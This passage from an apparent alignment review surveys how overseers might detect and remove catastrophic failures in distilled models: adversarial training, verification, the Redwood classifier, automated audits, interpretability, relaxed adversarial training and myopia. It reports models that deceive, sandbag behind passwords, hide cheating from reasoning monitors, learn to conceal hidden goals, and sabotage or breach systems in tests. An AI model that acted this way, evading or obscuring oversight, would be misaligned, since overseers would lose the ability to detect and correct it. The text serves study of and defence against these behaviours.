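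Rohin Shah thought an adversary with enough extra information might find every way the student could fail, but he objected that it would be very hard to know that it had. This matters when developers decide whether to deploy the student, because a search that finds nothing looks the same to them whether the student has no failures or the adversary wasn't good enough to find them.

### Proving that no bad input exists

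Verification aims to prove that a model behaves acceptably on every input. DeepMind (2019) presented it alongside adversarial testing and robust training as a way to find and remove bugs in learned models.

One proof would be a list of every input with a check that each is safe, but this would be as long as the complete search. Shorter proofs cover many inputs at once, usually by allowing for some situations that can't happen. Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

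$$y=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-0.5)$$

The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y can't be more than 1. This proves that the network is safe if only outputs above 1.2 are catastrophic. If the limit is 0.8, the network is still safe because y is never more than 0.5, but the calculation can't prove it. The calculation treats the two terms as if they could vary independently, so it includes a case that the adversary can't produce, in which the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

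Christiano hoped that developers could train models to be easier to verify and would need to prove only an undemanding property that the models satisfy by a wide margin. Never doing anything catastrophic might be such a property, but giving the same answer as the amplified system is too demanding to qualify.

Developers also have to specify what they want to prove, and nobody can write a formula for a catastrophic transit plan. One of Christiano's suggestions is to use a model of the overseer as the specification. Developers would have to trust that model, but it could be much slower than the student because they would need it only for the proof. Successful verification would then give them a student that is both fast and reliable.

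Amplification could extend this from round to round. Suppose the developers have a trusted model of the person and a trusted first helper. These give them a trusted model of the first amplified system, which they can use to verify the next student. That student then becomes the helper in a more capable trusted system, which they can use to verify its successor. This argument is also inductive, and it still needs a starting point. Christiano suggested beginning with a narrow range of questions, with weaker models, or with an explicit set of reasoning steps instead of a human.

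Shah thought this was possible in theory but would take a great deal of computation. Verification methods usually rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification, but here each consultation might mean running a thousand copies of a model. He also expected a worst-case guarantee to take orders of magnitude more consultations than training does. Christiano replied that this isn't always true. If the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task takes up nearly all of the model's capacity, verification might add little computation. Shah agreed that the computation required was therefore not a clear obstruction, but neither of them had a method that works on a large network.

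### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research tried to make a classifier very reliable through adversarial training, in a project that Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model that reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. They counted any new sentence that introduced an injury to a character as a catastrophe, and they trained a second network, the classifier, to reject such sentences.

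Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on about 166,000 examples, mostly from fan fiction. Contractors then wrote injurious passages that it wrongly accepted, GPT-3 paraphrased these, and contractors made a third set with a special editing tool. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier with all the new examples so far, which replaced some of the original ones so that the total stayed the same.

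The training roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to find a failure in the classifier, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. Passages that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests that the training fixed some failures without creating many new ones.

The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The test set had 100,033 examples, of which 2,447 were injurious. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, and one intermediate classifier missed three. Much of this reliability came from a very strict threshold. The final classifier rejected anything it gave more than about a 0.18% chance of being injurious, and so rejected a quarter of the harmless examples. This hardly reduced quality, since raters preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one 49.4% of the time. However,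 many sentences can continue a story, and a strict filter might do more damage on a task with fewer acceptable answers, such as writing a transit plan.

The project also shows that a deliberate search can be much cheaper than random sampling. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the original filter by random sampling would take about 30,000 labelled examples and cost $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. The comparison favours the contractors because they could write any sentence, including ones the story model would hardly ever produce.

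Redwood later regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. After publication, a team member took about 40 minutes to write a passage describing an unmistakable, gruesome death that the final classifier accepted. Redwood also suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of its attackers' examples. In the podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He thought the contractors had explored only some of the possible attacks and had tended to reuse a few strategies.

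These failures were benign. The classifier was small and often failed to understand that someone had been hurt. A larger model would probably have done better, but that improvement would have taught researchers little about alignment. Redwood concluded that future experiments should use catastrophes that take skill to cause. A well-intentioned model should easily avoid these, since it only has to refrain from planning them. But a deceptive model would also look for ways around the search, a problem the researchers didn't face in this experiment.

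### Removing a failure after finding it

The game assumes that training on a catastrophic transcript fixes the underlying fault. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models a fault and then trying to remove it. In one case, models learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The researchers measured how often models gave the hinted answer to questions they answered correctly without the hint.

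One study compared training on correct worked answers with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a new adversarial method. In the adversarial method, the model often has to continue from partway through one of the cheating model's answers, and it earns a reward for recovering. As in DAgger, the model trains on the situations that follow its own mistakes.

| | gpt-oss-20b: followed hint | gpt-oss-20b: accuracy without hint | Qwen3-4B: followed hint | Qwen3-4B: accuracy without hint |
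|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating model | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| Trained on correct answers | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| New method | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

Training on correct answers is closest to what an overseer would do in plain distillation, and it removed most of the cheating. The repair also has to last, because each round of amplification trains M again. He and colleagues tested whether it would by training the repaired models further, either on the data that had caused the fault or on unrelated reasoning problems. In most settings, the fault was least likely to return after the new method, and the advantage was clearest when the misbehaviour was broad and had no single trigger. But when they trained the smaller model much further on cheating, the repair from correct answers lasted longer.

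All of this work started with a fault that the researchers knew about. The results are encouraging for the part of Christiano's game that comes after the adversary wins, but they are not evidence about whether the adversary would win.

### Automated audits

Automated auditing tools now closely resemble that game. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model receives a short description of a scenario and simulates the users and tools that the target model interacts with. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another model then reviews the transcripts, filling the role of Christiano's oracle. Petri's first trial, which used 111 starting instructions on 14 leading models, found cases of deception and of models undermining oversight.

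Such searches continue to find new problems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports that leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers in test scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan et al., 2026) later found that an auditing agent with enough computing power could reproduce similar behaviours from general descriptions, but that standard alignment tests didn't measure most of them. An overseer likewise has to think of a kind of failure, or at least recognise it, before a search can help.

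*AuditBench* (Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested audits on 56 language models built with known hidden behaviours. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and wouldn't admit to it when asked. An investigator agent tried to find the behaviour with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that used other models to write varied questions for the target model. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the agent.

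Audits were also less successful on models that had learned their hidden behaviours from demonstrations than on models that had learned them from invented documents, and better adversarial training made audits harder still. This is a bad sign for distillation, because a student learns from demonstrations. Developers shouldn't treat an audit that finds nothing after adversarial training as proof that a behaviour is gone. The adversarial training here was part of creating the hidden behaviours, though, so the result doesn't prove that training a student on its failures would teach it to hide them.

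Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers this a key problem and built a more realistic version of Petri that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make tests harder to recognise, and a later version can run the target model with the same instructions and software it would have in real use.

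Christiano suggested changing the real inputs so that they are easier to fake. Iterated amplification may make this unusually practical. A helper that receives only a short sub-question about bus fares has much less information for telling a test from real work than an agent with access to a company's whole computer system. The student that answers users' original questions would still see much more than this helper.

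## Inspecting the distilled model's internals

A student that recognises tests can behave well in all of them, but the recognition still has to happen somewhere in its network. An overseer who could read the student's internal activity might detect that recognition, or see what the student is aiming for, without having to trick it into misbehaving.

### Informed oversight

An overseer can be smarter than the student and still misjudge its answers. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong overseer that rewards a weaker agent according to how good the agent's actions look. The agent has an incentive to do its best only if the overseer's estimates account for everything the agent could know about its own actions. Informed oversight is the problem of meeting that condition. In Christiano's example, an AI whose job is to write original fiction could copy from an obscure book, and a much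 smarter overseer who had never read the book would reward it for originality.

Wei Dai asked why the overseer can't just give a low score to anything it doesn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that a student that could never use them would lose out to AI systems that could.

Plain imitation avoids part of the problem because the overseer writes its own answer instead of judging the student's. Christiano thought imitation would still need informed oversight for inner alignment, since an overseer looking for a hidden goal has to know what the student knows.

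Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define when an overseer knows enough. Asking the student what it believes isn't reliable, because it may not answer honestly. The definition therefore covers every belief that someone could reasonably infer from how the student works, much as one might infer from a chess program's moves that it expects a certain line to lose. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that a new tram tunnel will flood at 10%, but the student's choices make sense only if it puts the chance at 60%. The overseer knows enough if a person who learned both numbers would still say 10%. In simplified form, with p for the overseer's estimate of a quantity X and q for the student's,

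$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid p,q]=p$$

If the student's number would move the person's estimate towards 60%, the student has information that the overseer lacks. It could then recommend the tunnel for a bad reason without the overseer noticing.

The student's knowledge is in its weights, so developers could share it by letting the overseer use them. They could train a helper jointly with the student, using the same weights and internal activity, to answer the overseer's questions about the student's work. If part of the network already represents the fact that the tunnel floods, the helper can draw on it. The overseer could also consult individual training examples. Christiano didn't think any of these practical schemes would be enough without further ideas. Even with access to the student's knowledge, the helper may not report it, especially when nobody can check its answers.

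Suppose the training process somehow searched for ways to deceive the overseer and stored the results in the weights as a kind of lookup table. The finished student wouldn't do any searching itself, so an overseer looking for beliefs or plans about deception might find none. To detect the deception, the overseer would have to understand the whole training process, which in iterated amplification includes the earlier versions of M.

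### Christiano's argument for transparency

Nobody can examine everything in a large network, but Christiano argued in 2018 that inspectors can look for malign failures by inspecting the student as it answers ordinary questions, without having to imagine every strange one. Gradient descent makes part of a network capable only by adjusting it where it affects the training loss, so a part that does nothing on the training questions can't become intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use parts that also run on training questions. The argument doesn't apply to benign failures, since an untrained part of a network can easily produce nonsense.

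Christiano imagined human evolution as an alien project to breed mathematicians. The aliens test people's behaviour and conclude that people always solve the problems they are given. If the aliens could look inside people's heads, they might find that people solve the problems only because they expect to die otherwise. That motive is active during ordinary work, long before anyone has a chance to escape.

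Rohin Shah thought the argument assumed that a model won't generalise well beyond its training questions. He had some sympathy for this assumption but wasn't confident in it. Christiano said he hadn't meant to assume it. He argued that an intelligent part of the model may work well on new questions, but it must also have done something on the training questions, because it became intelligent only by doing well on those. Shah said this made sense, and traced his misunderstanding to a sentence that seemed to rule out intelligent behaviour on unfamiliar questions.

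The clarified argument is convincing about the student's ability to plan, but less so about what the student plans for. A student could have a good route planner and a simple switch that changes the planner's goal when a password appears. The planner would run on every training question. The switch would need only a few weights and no intelligence, and it would stay off throughout training. Inspectors would find the planner, which they expected, and could easily miss the switch.

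However, there is no obvious reason why imitation would produce such a switch. A student that waits for a chance to defect would more plausibly keep checking whether the overseer is watching. Christiano thought a model with a malign failure must in some sense be testing for the right conditions during training. If so, the model runs this check even on ordinary questions, and inspectors could look for it there.

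The argument also has to cover everything the student's weights were ever trained on. A student that starts as a capable language model may have parts that became intelligent earlier and do little during distillation. For example, the student that matched an English-only teacher kept a hidden ability in Korean, which inspectors could have missed if they had watched only the distillation run.

One critic objected that a student might spend 99% of its thinking on behaving well and a hidden 1% on whether to defect, and that only a complete understanding of the network would reveal the 1%. Christiano called this a tricky problem, but didn't think the critic had shown that it required complete understanding. He argued that if the student isn't trying to hide this thinking, only gradient descent could make it hard to find, and gradient descent should preserve such thinking only where it is tied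 to the machinery that produces good answers. If the student is trying to hide it, inspectors can look for the effort to hide.

### Inspecting between rounds

Hubinger compares two ways of adding inspection to iterated amplification. In one, intermittent oversight, Amp(M) uses transparency tools and adversarial attacks to inspect M whenever the imitation target changes. If it finds deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour, the developers can fix the problem or try a different approach before M helps train its successor.

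This timing keeps the overseer at least as strong as M's imitation target, because the overseer can be that same system or a newer one. But M may surpass its target through compression. If the overseer needs a thousand calls to assess one transit plan and M learns to do it in one, M could assess a thousand plans with the same number of calls. M may also have learned patterns across millions of training answers, while the overseer produced each of those answers separately. The overseer could then answer any single question better than M and still lack information that M has learned.

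Intermittent oversight comes too late if M becomes deceptive between inspections and learns to hide it before the next one. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests a way to limit this risk. The developers save copies of M as it trains. If M needs at least n training steps to become able to fool the overseer, the overseer inspects it at least every n steps. When the overseer finds a fault, it runs a binary search over the saved copies to find where the fault began, which takes about ten inspections for 1,000 copies. The developers then resume training from just before the fault, with a change to prevent it.

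This works only if training changes M gradually and the developers know roughly how large n is. Wei Dai thought future training methods might make sudden jumps. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if they did, but gave no way to measure n.

### Adding the verdict to the loss

Hubinger's other scheme, relaxed adversarial training, makes the overseer's verdict part of the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda\,\hat P(\text{catastrophe})$$

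The last term is Amp(M)'s estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and λ sets its weight relative to imitation. The penalty applies throughout training, so it could steer M away from deception before deception starts.

To estimate the probability, an adversary describes a kind of question, and the overseer judges how likely such a question is and how likely M is to behave unacceptably on it. The penalty uses the description with the highest product:

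$$\hat P\approx\max_{\alpha}\;\Pr[\alpha]\times\Pr[\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha]$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance that M will receive the solution to a famous cryptographic puzzle. The overseer can't tell what M would do then, so it puts the chance of unacceptable behaviour at 30%, which gives a product of 0.3%. The chance that M will receive a question about trams is 20%, but the overseer understands how M handles these questions and puts the chance of unacceptable behaviour at 0.01%, which gives a product of 0.002%. The penalty is the larger product, 0.3%, and M can reduce it by making its behaviour in the puzzle case easier to understand.

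The overseer should be uncertain by default, so a student that nobody can understand fails the check. This is safer than assuming a student is harmless until someone finds a fault. But it works only if developers can find a student that is both competitive and transparent enough to convince the overseer. *Relaxed adversarial training* treats this as the most critical condition. Intermittent oversight has the same problem, because without such a student, M will never pass an inspection.

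Relaxed adversarial training comes too late if M is already deceptive when training starts and can fool the overseer, because the penalty will then be low when it should be high. It may also need much more of the overseer's time. Developers could train a fast model to predict the overseer's verdicts between real inspections, though M might then learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

### Learning to pass the inspection

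Training can reduce the penalty by removing a bad goal from M or by changing M's internals so that the overseer no longer detects the goal. Hubinger warns that training on the overseer's verdict may therefore produce "obfuscated models" that pass inspection without being safe. The incentive to obscure M's internals may be even stronger with approval-based training, since fooling the human already benefits M.

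Suppose M has a bad goal and fails inspection. Each retraining has a 10% chance of removing the goal, a 10% chance of only hiding it, and an 80% chance of changing nothing. If the developers retrain M until it passes, it will almost certainly pass eventually, but half the time it will still have the goal. This can also happen under intermittent oversight if developers retrain after every failed inspection, although gradient descent on the verdict searches for a way to pass far more efficiently.

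In 2018, Christiano similarly worried that many rounds of finding failures and training them away might remove only the failures that people can understand. He thought developers who aren't confident in their methods should treat any potentially catastrophic failure they see as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Experiments have since shown that models can learn this kind of concealment. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a reasoning model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning. Written reasoning is probably easier to change than the internal activity that produces it, so this is only indirect evidence about inspecting internals.

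Sheshadri and colleagues trained the AuditBench models to conceal their hidden behaviours. They collected conversations in which a model confessed to its behaviour and had another model rewrite the replies to remove the confession. They trained some models only on the rewritten replies, and trained others on the original confessions as well, as examples of what to avoid. Training against the confessions made the models confess less often, but they still had the hidden behaviours.

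### Checking for myopia

The overseer could check for a simpler property that rules out deception, instead of looking for deception itself. *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (Hubinger, writing as evhub, 2019) proposes myopia, which should remove a model's reason to wait for a later chance to defect.

Myopia has the advantage that it can be defined by how a model works. An overseer could therefore verify it by inspecting the model, whereas verifying a property of the model's behaviour means testing every input. A myopic model can predict what will happen after it answers, as long as it doesn't choose the answer for the sake of those effects. Hubinger compares this to a "stop gradient", an instruction in machine learning code that blocks optimization along one path. Such one-way restrictions may be fairly common. For example, an agent that cares about the world will correct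 its beliefs to match the world, but it won't change the world to match its beliefs.

An overseer checking for myopia only has to establish that later consequences don't influence the student's choice. It doesn't need to know what a deceptive student wants or when it would defect. Such a student could try to disguise the influence of later consequences, but the overseer would at least know what to look for.

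Imitation complicates this check. A student that copies a human's advice to buy land for a future railway has to forecast the next thirty years, because the human does. It properly uses those forecasts to work out what the human would say. The overseer has to distinguish this student from one that recommends buying the land because its own objective is to get the railway built. Both students may contain the same forecasts and give the same advice, and Hubinger's post doesn't give a procedure for telling them apart by inspecting the network.

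Hubinger also points out that a myopic model could search for a policy and choose one that isn't myopic, so the overseer would have to check that anything the model creates is also myopic. In the comments, alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that a system that optimizes only for the next second would use up the world's resources in half a second if that helped it meet its objective. Hubinger would combine myopia, to rule out deception, with adversarial training, to deal with ordinary proxy goals, and a task that developers have separate reasons to trust, such as imitating a human with helpers.

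### Audits of planted behaviours

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model to do whatever it predicted its reward models would score highly, including exploiting their flaws. Four teams then investigated it without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only query the model, didn't. This is encouraging for iterated amplification, where the overseer could have both kinds of access. But the successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the result doesn't show how much they gained from inspecting its internals.

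Sheshadri and colleagues measured the value of each tool separately. Their investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and made ten guesses about each target's hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right, which happened 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used another model to write varied passages for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

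Tools for inspecting the target's internals helped less. Among models with the milder training against confession, these tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents. For models that had learned it from demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%. The agent did worse when it had a tool that added a direction associated with honesty to the target's internal activity, succeeding only 22.3% of the time overall.

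The poor result on demonstrations is especially relevant here because those models were students. A version of Claude had acted out each behaviour in 3,000 conversations, and the target learned to imitate these along with 3,000 ordinary conversations. However, some of the failures came from the investigator agent rather than the tools. The agent sometimes made little use of a tool, couldn't separate signal from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. A stronger investigator, such as an amplified system, might do better.

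Even with the best of these results, a clean audit would be only modest evidence of safety. Suppose 1% of students have a hidden goal, and an audit detects it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A student that passes would still have about a 0.4% chance of having a hidden goal.

False alarms can be a serious problem too, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A sandbagging model conceals its abilities, so the game tested detection of hidden abilities rather than hidden goals. A red team built five models, some of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave models harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A blue team spent 160 person-hours investigating the models with transcripts, prompts and probes for deception. It classified only one model correctly,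 missing a sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

The probes did better than methods that used only outputs, and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. But the harmless habits also triggered them, and the blue team found it hard to know when to trust them. Sandbaggers were harder to detect from their outputs when the red team had trained them to imitate a real weaker model. Matching the weaker model's probabilities, as students match their teacher's in many kinds of distillation, also helped hide the sandbagging.

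Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Taylor and colleagues restored the sandbaggers' full performance by training them on a single correct answer from the test. Some benign models also improved with this training, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The training may also work less well on a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goal.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. A short round of training gave each AuditBench model exactly one main behaviour to find. Earlier research found that simple interpretability tools can sometimes recover the contents of the invented documents from models trained on them. A goal that developed over many rounds of distillation would not come from such documents, and might be spread more widely through the network. Investigators also wouldn't know whether there was anything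 to find.

In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find. The red team trained its sandbaggers directly to underperform, so they didn't have to reason about when or why to do it, and monitoring their reasoning couldn't expose them. A student that hid its abilities for a purpose might have to work out when hiding them was worthwhile, which would give inspectors more to find, but it might also adapt to resist inspection. Christiano's argument for transparency concerns failures that require intelligence. Responding to a password requires almost none, so the blue team's failure is only weak evidence against his argument.
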